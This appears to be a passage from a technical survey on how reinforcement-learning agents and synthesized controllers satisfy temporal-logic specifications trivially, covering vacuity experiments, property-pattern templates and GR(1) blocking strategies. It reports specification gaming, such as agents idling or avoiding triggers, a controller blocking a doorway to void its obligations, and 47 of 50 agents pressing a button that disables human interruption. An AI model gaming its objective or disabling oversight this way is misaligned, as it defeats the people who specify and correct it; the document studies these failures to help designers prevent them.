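Bacchiani then trained agents on this lake with tabular Q-learning, using 50 random seeds for each of three rewards. These were the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula, the sparse acceptance reward, and distance shaping, the potential-based scheme whose expected return is c + kP. Because the world is small, he could compute the exact optimum and compare each learner with it.

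| Training reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% confidence interval | Vacuous policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Distance shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The counts in the last column were calculated from the published averages. The lake is deterministic, so each learned policy produces a single trace and scores either 0 or 1. One policy trained on the task reward did not satisfy the formula and has no score.

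Sparse reward produced vacuous policies much more often than shaping did, even though both rewards have exactly the same optimal policies and the two eight-move paths tie under each. The difference comes from which of the tied policies the learner tends to find. Sparse reward may lead to more vacuity because an agent that steps on "act" early in training has one more way to fail before it learns where "reset" is, but the experiment does not test this. Even with shaping, nearly half of the policies avoided the trigger.

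When two policies perform equally well, Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the one that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards such a policy. He repeated the FrozenLake experiment with rewards ten times larger and smaller, with a different learning algorithm, and with other learning rates and exploration schedules. FrozenLake remains his only clean case of equally good policies where whether a policy satisfies the specification trivially depends on the training reward.

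### When every policy avoids the trigger

In the Taxi task, the specification requires a pickup and a drop-off, so a taxi that stays parked fails. It also requires the taxi to visit location R whenever a maintenance warning comes on. Bacchiani trained five seeds for each of the three rewards, with 22 steps per episode. Every policy delivered its passenger and avoided triggering the warning. The delivery requirement therefore prevented idleness, but the policies still satisfied the maintenance clause trivially.

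Bacchiani labels this result "invariance" and advises engineers not to credit the learner for it. He applies the label when either a floor forces the clause's role or every learner produces the same outcome. Agreement among 15 policies is weak evidence that the taxi could not have encountered the warning and still delivered its passenger. If it could not, the clause is redundant in this environment. Otherwise, we don't know how these policies would respond to a warning.

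Other tasks show why a vacuity score needs interpretation. In one version of OfficeWorld, the agent may collect coffee and mail in either order, and the formula lists both orders. For each order, about half of the learned policies never used it, whatever the training reward. This is harmless because a single trip needs only one order. In a water-tank controller, the audited clauses concern switching the valve, and the dynamics force the controller to switch it. Policies trained on the formula therefore scored 0 for vacuity because of the dynamics rather than any special merit in the reward.

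If the policy fails the formula, the audit ends at its first question. On a nine-by-nine grid where the agent must visit colored squares in order, neither the task reward nor the sparse reward produced a satisfying policy in any of 28 seeds, after one and two million episodes respectively. Distance shaping succeeded in all 28. Shaping cannot change which policies are best, but here it determined whether the learner found one. In another task, the ordinary reward favored pressing a button that disables human interruption, and 47 of the 50 agents trained on it pressed it. Bacchiani recommends changing the training method in the first case and reviewing the conflicting objectives in the second before comparing vacuity scores.

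### Why adding a clause and retraining may prove nothing

Comparing the policies from one training run with a clause and one without it can mislead a designer about whether the clause influenced training. Bacchiani's Theorem 1 explains why.

Let φₛ be stronger than φ_w, meaning every trace that satisfies φₛ also satisfies φ_w. Any policy that satisfies φₛ with probability 1 is optimal for both formulas, under the sparse acceptance reward and under distance shaping.

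The policy satisfies φₛ, and therefore φ_w, with probability 1, which is the highest possible. Since both rewards rank policies by satisfaction probability, the policy is optimal for both formulas under either reward.

On the frozen lake, suppose the weaker formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hole and the stronger one adds the reset clause. Both eight-move paths are optimal for both formulas. A designer might train on the weaker formula and get the path that avoids "act", then retrain on the stronger one and get the path through "reset". This would not show that the clause taught the agent to reset, because other random seeds could have reversed the results. Training with many seeds per formula would show whether the clause changes how often the agent learns each path, but any such change would still reflect how the learner breaks ties.

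The theorem also lets a designer check for a vacuous optimal policy before training on φ. The designer can train an agent on the strengthened formula φ[ψ ← ⊥] and see whether it succeeds. This formula implies φ, so any policy that satisfies it with certainty is vacuous and optimal for φ. For the parcel robot, the strengthened formula is G ¬request, which is always satisfied if the counter stays shut.

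If no policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty, the theorem does not apply, and adding a clause may change the optimum. Adding F request to the parcel specification lowers the shut counter's satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. An open counter satisfies the new formula with probability 0.72, so the best policy changes from shut to open.

Bacchiani also checked how often weakening a published specification gives a usable experiment. He parsed 173 specifications, 149 from DeepLTL, a system that trains agents on many LTL tasks, and 24 from work on reward machines. Together they contain 4,526 occurrences of subformulas. For 3,482 of these, weakening the occurrence gave the same formula as weakening another, so the experiment could not isolate either. A second, overlapping check flagged 1,297 occurrences as indispensable to the whole formula. Only 631, or about 14 percent, passed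 the screen. He trained no agents on these specifications, so the figures measure how often the experiment is badly defined, not how often policies are vacuous.

To confirm that a valid comparison can detect an influence on training, he ran a control on FrozenLake with two mutually exclusive objectives. One required the agent to visit "act" and the other forbade it. Agents could satisfy either one perfectly for the same task return, and all 50 seeds for each objective learned to do so. He then measured how much the two groups differed in the squares they visited. The squared maximum mean discrepancy was 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to random seeds alone (p = 0.0005). Two groups of successful learners had to differ here, so the control validates the measurement but gives little evidence about subtler clauses.

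All this evidence comes from one single-author preprint, and every trained agent ran in an environment small enough for a program to compute exact answers. In larger environments, one can still estimate the vacuity score from sampled traces, but the environmental floor is much harder to find. Two simpler checks need only a simulator.

### Scoring a policy that does nothing

Before training, a designer can run a script that does nothing and see how well it scores. For the parcel robot, this script scores 1.00 while a robot that opens the counter scores 0.92, which reveals the fault.

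This check also detects trivial behavior that the vacuity score does not. The motionless warehouse robot satisfies G ¬collision trivially but not vacuously, so its vacuity score is 0. The do-nothing script gets a perfect score on the same formula, which shows the designer that a policy can satisfy it without doing any work.

Designers of benchmarks for AI agents have found the same flaw. τ-bench gives agents customer-service requests and grades them mainly on the final state of a database. In some tasks the right response is to refuse, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the grade does not show whether the agent checked the ticket or ignored the customer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38 percent of the airline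 tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks, or about 4 percent.

Trivial strategies other than idleness are also worth scripting. *StoreBench* (2026), a training environment for agents that run an online shop, runs six scripted policies before setting the pass mark. One does nothing, one ships everything without making any decisions, and one tries every reward exploit that the designers believe they have closed. The script that ships everything earned a median of 65 percent of the best script's score. A lenient pass mark would have let it through, but the designers set theirs high enough that it never passes.

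A script that acts at random exposes criteria that are too easy to meet by luck. After such a test, *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from behavioral experiments, tightened two pass criteria, dropped one and replaced another. In 100 new random sessions, the script's pass rate was below 50% on every remaining criterion.

The do-nothing script would not have revealed trivial satisfaction on FrozenLake or Taxi, because it never reaches the goal or delivers a passenger. Those tasks need a script that does all the required work and avoids only the trigger. If that script scores as well as the intended behavior, the objective gives the agent no reason to encounter the trigger.

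### Forcing the trigger

A tester can put the trained policy in the situation it has been avoiding. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* recommends choosing starting conditions under which the "if" part of the specification always holds. For policies in a simulator, *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state together with a key that fixes all the simulator's random draws. A tester could start the parcel robot with the counter open and a customer waiting. Since one key only shows whether the robot delivers under one set of draws, the tester could repeat the test with many keys to estimate its delivery rate.

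If a simulator cannot start from an arbitrary state, testers can replay a recorded sequence of actions and then hand control to the policy. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) used this method on agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search program first found a run that completes the level and marked the moments at which a wrong move would make losing a life unavoidable. The testers replayed the run up to one of these moments and let the agent play the next 40 steps, ten times per test. They left out positions from which even a perfect player would lose a life.

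The agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38 percent of these tests, and the safest agent failed 10 percent. The agent with the most failures did best at the early danger points, which it had explored most in training. This suggests that a policy that avoids its trigger may respond poorly when the trigger does occur, because it will have had little practice at the response.

A forced test measures what the policy can do once the trigger has occurred, while a vacuity score from ordinary episodes measures whether the policy lets the trigger occur. If the idle parcel robot learned to deliver during early exploration, it could serve 90 percent of the customers a tester puts in front of it and still have a vacuity score of 1, because it never opens the counter itself.

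## Which standard specification templates hold when their opening event never happens?

A designer can often predict trivial satisfaction before training by looking at the template behind a requirement. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) catalogues templates for engineers who find temporal logic hard to write. Each template, called a property pattern, uses letters as placeholders for the designer's own events. The designer combines each pattern with a scope, the part of a run where the requirement applies.

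### Patterns and scopes

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, and five patterns account for 501 of them:

- Absence: P never happens.
- Existence: P happens at least once.
- Universality: P holds at every step.
- Precedence: P does not happen before S.
- Response: whenever P happens, S happens then or later.

Any of these can apply over one of five scopes:

- Global: the whole run.
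- Before R: from the start to the first R.
- After Q: from the first Q to the end.
- Between Q and R: every stretch from a Q to the next R.
- After Q until R: the same stretches, plus a final one that begins with Q and never reaches an R.

A scope includes the step that opens it but not the step that closes it.

The global response was by far the most common combination, with 241 examples. The parcel robot's rule, G(request → F delivered), has this form. Only 73 of the specifications that fit a pattern used a narrower scope, and 44 of those were absence rules. Narrower scopes may become more common when a catalogue makes them easy to write. In the specifications that Dwyer's own group wrote, the share with narrower scopes rose from 5 percent before the catalogue existed to 33 percent afterwards.

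Dwyer and colleagues treat a scope as optional, so a specification is true if the events that delimit its scope never occur. All twenty combinations of the five patterns with a scope narrower than the whole run therefore hold on a run without those events. This convention makes sense for checking a finished program, because a program that never locks files should not fail a rule about what happens between locking a file and unlocking it. But a learning agent can satisfy any scoped rule by avoiding the events that delimit its scope.

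With a global scope, absence, precedence and response still hold if P never happens, but existence fails. Universality fails as soon as P is false, although a robot can satisfy it by standing still if P is true in that state.

### Stronger versions

The published formulas in this table come from Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a page on the catalogue's website.

| Scope and pattern | Published formula | Holds for free if | Stronger version |
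|---|---|---|---|
| Global response | G(P → F S) | P never happens | F P ∧ G(P → F S) |
| Absence before R | F R → (¬P U R) | R never happens | ¬P U R |
| Existence after Q | G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P) | Q never happens | F(Q ∧ F P) |
| Absence between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)) | Q never happens, or no R follows it | F(Q ∧ ¬R) ∧ G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P U R)) |
| Existence after Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R))) | Q never happens | F(Q ∧ ¬R) ∧ the published formula |

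If R never happens, the "absence before R" template holds even if the forbidden event occurs. Suppose a robot must not drop a parcel before reaching the customer. If the robot never reaches the customer, it satisfies the rule however many parcels it drops. The stronger version removes the condition "if R happens", so the robot must reach the customer without dropping anything on the way.

The formula for "existence after Q" includes G ¬Q as an alternative, so it holds if Q never happens. In his master's thesis, *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns*, Bryndin (2010) notes that some users may want an existence rule to fail when its scope is absent. For them he adds a pattern called Strong Existence, with formulas for all five scopes. The stronger versions of the two existence rules in the table are his. He also defines the scopes exactly, proves that his formulas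 match those definitions, and corrects a stray bracket in the published formula for existence after Q.

Real-time versions of the response pattern limit how long the response may take, but they too hold if the trigger never occurs.

### Opening and closing the counter

A between scope has two delimiters, so an agent can escape the rule by never opening an interval or by never closing one. Suppose the parcel robot must deliver at least one parcel between opening its counter and closing it. The published template for existence between Q and R gives

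G((open ∧ ¬close) → (¬close W (delivered ∧ ¬close))).

W is a weaker form of "until". The formula p W q holds if p U q holds or if p holds for the rest of the run. So once the counter opens, it must not close before a delivery, but it need not close at all. Here "open" and "close" mark the moments when the counter opens and closes.

The designer could add F open, which requires an opening, or G(open → F close), which requires every opening to lead to a closing.

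| What happens in the episode | Published rule | With F open | With G(open → F close) | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Open, deliver, close | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Open, close | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Open, then nothing | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Open, deliver, close, open again | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Either addition alone still allows a perfect score without guaranteeing a delivery. Suppose the robot can open at most once per episode and, as before, an open counter leads to a delivery with probability 0.72. Under the published rule, a robot that opens and always closes afterwards scores 0.72. A robot that closes only after a delivery scores 1, and so does one that never opens. A missing delivery becomes a violation only when the counter closes, so training teaches the robot to avoid closing before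 a delivery.

Adding only F open rules out never opening, but the robot can still score 1 by leaving the counter open whenever it has delivered nothing. Adding only G(open → F close) rules that out, but the robot can still score 1 by never opening. With both, the best possible score is 0.72, which the robot gets by opening, trying to deliver, and closing.

The combined rule still lets the robot stop after one delivery, and it counts the robot as failing on days when no customer comes. It also gives the robot an incentive to trigger the opening event with as little effort as possible.

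Bryndin's Strong Existence is slightly weaker than the two additions together. It requires at least one interval that opens and closes, and a delivery in every such interval, but it lets the robot leave a later interval open, so it accepts the last trace in the table.

Another option is to change the scope to "after open until close". For an existence rule, this replaces W with U, so the robot must deliver after every opening whether or not the counter ever closes. For an absence rule such as "never leave the counter unattended", the change extends the ban to intervals that never close. Neither rule requires the robot to open or close the counter.

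The result also depends on the labels. If a simulator can label the same step both "open" and "close", a robot can satisfy F open by opening and closing at once. The published rule doesn't cover that step, because it applies only where "open" holds and "close" does not. Bryndin's version avoids this loophole by requiring a step where "open ∧ ¬close" holds, followed by a closing.

Using "open" to label every step during which the counter is open also causes a problem. Bryndin points out that the catalogue's illustration shows one interval from the first Q to the next R, whereas the existence formula starts a new interval at every Q. A robot that opens, delivers a parcel and stays open for another step before closing would then break the rule, because no delivery follows its last "open" step. To satisfy the rule, it would have to deliver a parcel in the final step before closing.

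### Conditionals that fail without a trigger

Hardware engineers have an operator that fails when its trigger is missing. In SystemVerilog, a language for describing and checking circuits, an ordinary conditional passes vacuously just as it does in LTL, as ASIC World explains in its tutorial. The language gained a "followed-by" operator in 2009. AsFigo's *SVA* (2024) gives its definition:

A followed-by B = not (A implies not B).

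Followed-by succeeds only if A matches and B then holds, so it fails if A never matches. It is the negation of the implication "if A matches, B does not then hold", which is true when A never matches.

Replacing every conditional with followed-by would usually make the specification too strict. "Always, a request followed by a delivery" becomes G(request ∧ F delivered), which requires a new request at every step. Using "eventually" instead gives F(request ∧ F delivered), which the robot can satisfy by serving one customer and ignoring everyone else.

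A designer can keep the original rule and add the second formula:

G(request → F delivered) ∧ F(request ∧ F delivered).

If the first half holds, the second half is true exactly when somebody makes a request, so combining them is equivalent to adding F request. The operator is more useful for measuring coverage. AsFigo recommends it for cover statements, because a cover statement on an ordinary conditional can count a behavior as covered when its trigger never occurred.

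### Counting how often a rule applied

Process mining, which studies how organisations work from their recorded event logs, reports on conditional rules in more detail. Analysts write these rules in Declare, a language of templates much like the property patterns. In Response(a, b), a is the activation and b is the target. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) classifies each trace as satisfying a rule, violating it or satisfying it vacuously.

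Analysts also count individual activations. If a trace has two requests and only the first leads to a delivery, the trace violates the LTL rule, but counting activations gives one fulfilment and one violation. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes two ratios, fulfilments and violations as shares of all activations, which are both set to 0 if the log contains no activation. *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019) calls the share of satisfied activations the rule's support, and works through a log in which 8 of 10 activations satisfy the rule.

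These ratios distinguish the two parcel robots. Over 100 episodes with the counter open, about 80 customers make a request and 72 receive a parcel, so the fulfilment ratio is 0.9 and the violation ratio is 0.1. With the counter shut, both ratios are 0. The open counter therefore ranks first by fulfilment ratio but second by satisfaction probability.

The fulfilment ratio would still make a poor reward by itself. A robot that serves one easy customer and then shuts down for good has a ratio of 1, which is higher than the 0.9 of the robot that serves 72 out of 80. An auditor therefore needs the number of activations as well as the ratio.

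Even a count of fulfilments can overstate the work done. In the 2019 example, two activations in the same trace both count as satisfied because b occurs after them. A robot scored this way could let ten requests accumulate, deliver one parcel and be credited with ten fulfilments. Dwyer and colleagues also warn that response properties do not guarantee one response for each trigger.

### Patterns for robot missions

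*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) derives a catalogue of 22 patterns from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. Its movement patterns generally require the robot to act. "Visit" requires it to reach each listed location, F l₁ ∧ F l₂, and "patrolling" requires it to keep returning to each one, G F l₁ ∧ G F l₂. A robot parked elsewhere fails both. However, the paper defines patrolling on infinite traces. In an episode that ends, each half of the patrolling formula holds only if the robot is at that location on the last step, so a single robot could never patrol two separate places.

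The reaction patterns hold if the trigger never occurs. An instantaneous reaction, G(p₁ → p₂), requires the response at the same step as the trigger. The rule about sheltering at night in the Minecraft-like environment is an example. A prompt reaction requires the response at the next step, and a delayed reaction requires it at any later time. A bound reaction, G(p₁ ↔ p₂), requires an action exactly when the robot is in a certain place, and it also holds if the robot never goes there and never acts.

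Two patterns have the opposite problem and are violated if the event never happens. "Wait", written l₁ U p, requires a robot to stay at a location until a signal arrives. Because the strong "until" (U) requires the signal to arrive, the robot violates the formula if the signal never comes, even if it stays in place. "Past avoidance", (¬l₁) U p, requires the robot to stay out of a location until some condition holds, and it fails in the same way. The comparable rule in the older catalogue, precedence, uses the weak "until" (W) and would hold. U suits a designer who wants the robot to bring about p itself. If p depends on the environment, W avoids penalizing the robot for something it cannot control.

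Conditional rules are common in robot specifications. Menghi and colleagues classified 1,216 LTL formulas from example applications written in Spectra, a development environment for robots. They found some kind of reaction in 922 of them, about three quarters, and a visit in only 70. These counts do not measure how often the triggers occur in practice, and other formulas for the same robot may force the triggers to occur.

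### Templates in translators and training tasks

Some tools that translate English into temporal logic produce these templates directly. In PsAlM, from Menghi and colleagues, the user combines patterns in structured English and the tool generates the LTL formula. A user who chooses the delayed reaction pattern gets G(p₁ → F p₂), which holds if p₁ never occurs.

Choosing the pattern is harder than generating the formula. Two of the researchers independently matched 436 requirements in ordinary English to the catalogue and agreed on the patterns for only 112. At least one of them found 66 requirements impossible to express and another 102 ambiguous. Both thought the remaining 156 were clear but chose different patterns for them. A sentence such as "deliver every requested parcel" likewise doesn't specify whether anybody has to request one, so the translator has to decide.

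Maoz and Shalom extended their vacuity checker to GR(1) specifications that contain patterns. It detects redundant clauses but not avoidable triggers.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is thinner. Of the nine formulas that Bacchiani used to audit trained agents, six contain a conditional clause, and three of those are global responses. In one grid world with a moving enemy, the clause is G(enemy_near → F enemy_far), which an agent satisfies trivially if it never goes near the enemy. But Bacchiani supplied a formula for the audit when an environment came without one, so these nine don't reliably show what task suites contain. He also did not sort his 173 published specifications by pattern.

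Eight of his nine formulas also include an "eventually" clause, which an idle agent fails, as in the Taxi task.

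## Does adding a progress obligation stop the agent from idling?

When an agent satisfies a safety requirement by standing still, the designer will usually add a goal. The warehouse robot's G ¬collision becomes G ¬collision ∧ F shelf, and the probability that a motionless robot satisfies the specification falls from 1 to 0. A robot that reaches the shelf without a collision in 95 percent of episodes scores 0.95, so moving is now the better policy.

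The same repair works on the parcel robot if the robot can deliver only what a customer has requested. With F delivered added to G(request → F delivered), keeping the counter shut scores 0 and opening it scores 0.72. If "delivered" also counts parcels that nobody requested, the robot can deliver one at the start, keep the counter shut and score 1.

A goal forces only the work that it names: Bacchiani's taxis all delivered their passengers and still avoided the maintenance warning.

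### Why the formula does not reveal the missing goal

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This might suggest that every specification contains a hidden progress obligation that a designer could extract.

A specification's liveness part does not necessarily stop the agent from idling. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) defines the safety part of a property as the set of traces whose finite beginnings can all be extended to satisfy the property. The liveness part can be the property itself plus every trace outside the safety part. For G ¬collision, the safety part is G ¬collision itself, and the liveness part is G ¬collision ∨ F collision, which is true of every trace and so requires nothing. For the parcel rule, a delivery can still follow any beginning,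 so the safety part allows every trace and the liveness part is the rule itself, which the shut counter satisfies.

Even when a specification includes a goal, its liveness part is not unique. For G ¬collision ∧ F shelf, the construction yields F shelf ∨ F collision, or "eventually reach the shelf or crash". Nobody would choose that as a goal, but combined with G ¬collision it is equivalent to the original formula. The theorem applies to the formula as written, so the designer has to supply the intended goal.

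### Progress clauses in task languages

Some task languages make the goal hard to leave out. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced SPECTRL with four constructs:

- achieve b: condition b holds at some step.
- φ ensuring b: the trace satisfies φ, and b holds at every step.
- φ₁; φ₂: the trace satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂.
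- φ₁ or φ₂: the trace satisfies at least one of them.

Their example sends a robot to location q and then to location p while it avoids an obstacle O and keeps some fuel. Every specification must include an "achieve" goal, so "avoid O" is not valid on its own, but the language allows goals that require no work. "Achieve fuel > 0 ensuring avoid O" is a valid specification, and a parked robot with a full tank satisfies it at the first step.

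Reward machines let the designer decide whether to require progress. The one for the coffee task gives a reward only for a delivery, so an idle robot gets nothing. But as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, a reward machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current situation, action and result. Such a machine could reward the robot for each step on which no decoration breaks, and a robot that never moved would get every one of those rewards.

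Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, rank requirements instead. "Ensure" marks a safety requirement, "achieve" or "conquer" marks the single target, and "encourage" marks comfort requirements such as smooth steering. ("Conquer" means reaching the target and staying there.) A base reward of 1 for being at the target supplies the reason to move. The ranking enters through the shaping potential. With one requirement of each kind, the potential of a state is

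Ψ = s + s·t + s·t·c,

where s is 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise, and t and c measure how nearly the state meets the target and comfort requirements, from 0 to 1. A perfectly comfortable car that has hardly started, with t = 0.1, has a potential of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Halfway round the track its potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Comfort therefore earns little until the car makes progress. Since the agent receives the change in potential at each step, standing still earns no shaping reward at all.

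Berducci and colleagues compared this scheme with a reward called TLTL, which gives the whole formula, including the target, a single score at the end of the episode. They ran each trained policy for 50 random episodes.

| Task | TLTL: safe | TLTL: safe and reached target | Hierarchical: safe | Hierarchical: safe and reached target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 38% | 32% | 97% | 73% |
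| Following a car | 94% | 12% | 100% | 99% |
| Lunar lander | 92% | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| Walking robot | 96% | 45% | 96% | 96% |
| Walking robot, rough ground | 98% | 0% | 85% | 85% |

On two of the tasks, agents trained with TLTL were safe more than 90 percent of the time but never reached the target, even though the formula included it. A progress clause can make idling suboptimal, but a learner may still settle on something close to it. Berducci and colleagues suggest that when one number summarises many requirements, a dominant one can mask the rest. But the two rewards also differ in how often they give feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Another reward based on the whole formula produced the opposite fault on the driving task, where its policies were never safe.

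A soft requirement to keep moving is even weaker. The driving task's comfort requirements include a minimum speed, a maximum speed and gentle steering. Policies trained without any comfort requirements stayed above the minimum speed 89 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for policies trained with all of them, because the car slowed down to meet the others.

### One success or endless return

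One success satisfies an F goal. After the parcel robot makes its first delivery, reopening the counter can only lower its score, so the best policy is to serve one customer and close. The automata that SPECTRL builds are similar. Their only loops are for waiting in place, and finishing the task leads to a final state with nothing left to do.

An F goal requires success only once, while a G F goal requires it infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues call the first a reachability objective and the second a Büchi objective. A reward machine can specify a Büchi objective if the designer leaves out its terminal states, so that it keeps rewarding deliveries indefinitely.

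A progress obligation such as G F goal, which requires "goal" to hold infinitely often, does not always stop the agent from idling. If "goal" labels a place, a robot can satisfy the formula by driving there and parking, because the label holds at every later step. To prevent this, the designer can name two places that the robot has to alternate between, or attach the label to an event that the robot has to repeat, such as handing over a parcel.

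The agent may depend on others for an event like that. No robot can guarantee G F delivered if customers stop coming. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010) give an example of this problem in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*. In their factory, a robot arm moves two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press, and they want a controller that finishes products of both types infinitely often. Their synthesis program finds no such controller, because raw products might stop arriving. When they add the assumption that every product keeps arriving, the program finds one.

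*Making Liveness Requirements Executable in Behavioral Programming* (2024) addresses the same kind of obligation for ordinary programs. Programmers mark the states in which a goal is still outstanding, and the program then runs using an automaton or an MDP. For the parcel rule, a programmer would mark "delivery owed", but a counter that stays shut never enters that state.

### How a controller wins by blocking the door

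The factory specification has the form "if the environment makes progress, so must the system". Specifications in GR(1) have this form too:

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ).

The a's are assumptions about the environment and the g's are guarantees the system must provide. Designers can add safety conditions on both sides.

Suppose a robot works in a room with one door, and the specification G F visitor → G F served requires it to keep serving visitors if they keep arriving. The robot can satisfy the specification as follows.

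1. It drives into the doorway and stays there.
2. Nobody can enter, so "visitor" is false from then on.
3. G F visitor is therefore false.
4. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the trace satisfies the specification.

This strategy works whatever the visitors do, so a synthesis program accepts it as winning. In an MDP, its satisfaction probability is 1, so honest service can at best tie with it. If every visit carries even a small, fixed chance of a permanent breakdown, and visitors keep arriving afterwards, honest service eventually fails with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

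Blocking the doorway also excuses the robot from requests it has already ignored. A single ignored request violates G(request → F delivered). The door specification, however, requires deliveries only if infinitely many visitors arrive, so the robot can ignore a thousand visitors, then block the doorway, and still satisfy it.

The factory example has the same weakness. In the simplified model that D'Ippolito and colleagues use to introduce it, a product cannot arrive again until the arm has put it on the out tray. If the arm never picks up products of one type, those products cannot keep arriving. The assumption is then false, so the arm no longer has to finish anything.

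Synthesis programs do find such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze with two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle column. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that a second robot keeps visiting the other two. Slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, produced a solution in which the first robot waits until the second is in the upper row, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the specification is satisfied even though the first robot stops visiting the corners it was required to visit.

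### Remedies from reactive synthesis

One remedy is to write assumptions that the system cannot force the environment to break. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert call a specification non-well-separated if the system can satisfy it by forcing such a violation. Their tools detect the problem, compute a strategy by which the system could do this, and find a minimal set of assumptions responsible. The problem was common in the 79 specifications they tested. The Spectra development environment includes a check for it.

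The door specification fails this check, but the designer can repair it:

G F (visitor ∨ blocked) → G F served.

If the robot blocks the door forever, the "if" part of the specification is now true, and the robot violates the specification because it cannot serve visitors who can't get in. The repair adds no runtime overhead, but it depends on the label "blocked" covering every way of keeping people out. If the robot can lock the door or obstruct the corridor outside, it can still satisfy the specification by keeping visitors out.

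*Synthesizing nonanomalous event-based controllers for liveness goals* (D'Ippolito et al., 2013) addresses the same problem through the choice of assumptions. It shows that careless assumptions can lead to anomalous controllers and proposes a condition called assumption compatibility. Assumptions are compatible if the environment can achieve them under any controller, according to *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, the documentation for MTSA, the tool that implements the method. No controller can then win by making them false, but the designer has to give up or rewrite natural assumptions such as "visitors keep arriving", which some controller could always prevent from holding.

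Majumdar and colleagues leave the specification unchanged and restrict the strategy. They call a strategy non-conflicting if, at every point of every run, the environment can still meet its assumptions. The robot in the doorway violates this condition once it stays there permanently. The condition is more demanding than requiring an interesting witness, which only has to exist on one run. If the environment meets its assumptions whenever it can, a winning non-conflicting strategy ensures that both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

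The theoretical cost is small, since the number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. In the maze, the honest strategies were much larger and took longer to compute:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary synthesis | Non-conflicting synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
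| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Ordinary synthesis returned a blocking strategy in all of these mazes. Much of the difference in size arises because a blocking robot has little to do. When Majumdar and colleagues let the second robot jump over the first, so that blocking no longer worked, the two methods needed 3,926 and 6,000 states for the 3 × 20 maze.

A non-conflicting strategy may still block the environment in practice, because it only has to leave the environment some way to proceed, and the real environment may be unable to use it. In an example by Majumdar and colleagues, the second robot needs to recharge in the lower left corner before it continues to the upper right. If the first robot is in its way then, the assumption fails even though the strategy is formally non-conflicting. There may also be no winning strategy that is non-conflicting,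 and Majumdar and colleagues leave the search for a least harmful winning strategy to future work.

More recently, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*) presented a way to synthesise systems that never prevent an environment assumption from holding, even when the specification would allow them to. They also presented faster ways to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

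These methods are all for synthesis, and none of the papers trains a reinforcement learning agent. Well-separation looks the easiest to carry over to reinforcement learning, because the repair changes only the formula. A designer can build a reward from the repaired door specification as from any other. Checking for well-separation requires a model of the environment, which a learner usually lacks, but the designer could train a second agent to make the assumption false. If that agent succeeds, the specification is not well-separated.

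Non-conflictingness is harder to turn into a reward because it depends on the set of runs a policy leaves possible, not on any single trace. The same is true of the demand for an interesting witness. An RL version of non-conflictingness would need something like a witness floor, which here would be a minimum probability that a visitor arrives.

### What progress costs in risk

Adding a progress clause lowers the best achievable score, from 1 to 0.72 for the parcel robot. A team that approves only policies scoring above 0.9 would accept the idle policy under the old specification but reject every policy under the new one, so it has to lower its threshold when it adds the clause.

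An obligation to make progress forever can give good and bad policies the same score. If each trip carries an independent 2 percent risk of collision, a robot completes ten trips safely with probability 0.82 and a hundred with probability 0.13. Over infinitely many trips, the probability is 0. Every policy therefore scores 0 on G ¬collision ∧ G F delivered, including the one that never moves, so careful driving ranks no higher than idleness or recklessness.

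Sometimes the safety clause makes progress impossible. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a circuit that must answer every request with a later grant but must not issue a grant in the step after a "cancel" signal. If cancel signals arrive at every step, the circuit can never answer a request. Assuming that cancel signals never arrive would technically solve the problem, but the resulting circuit could ignore them.

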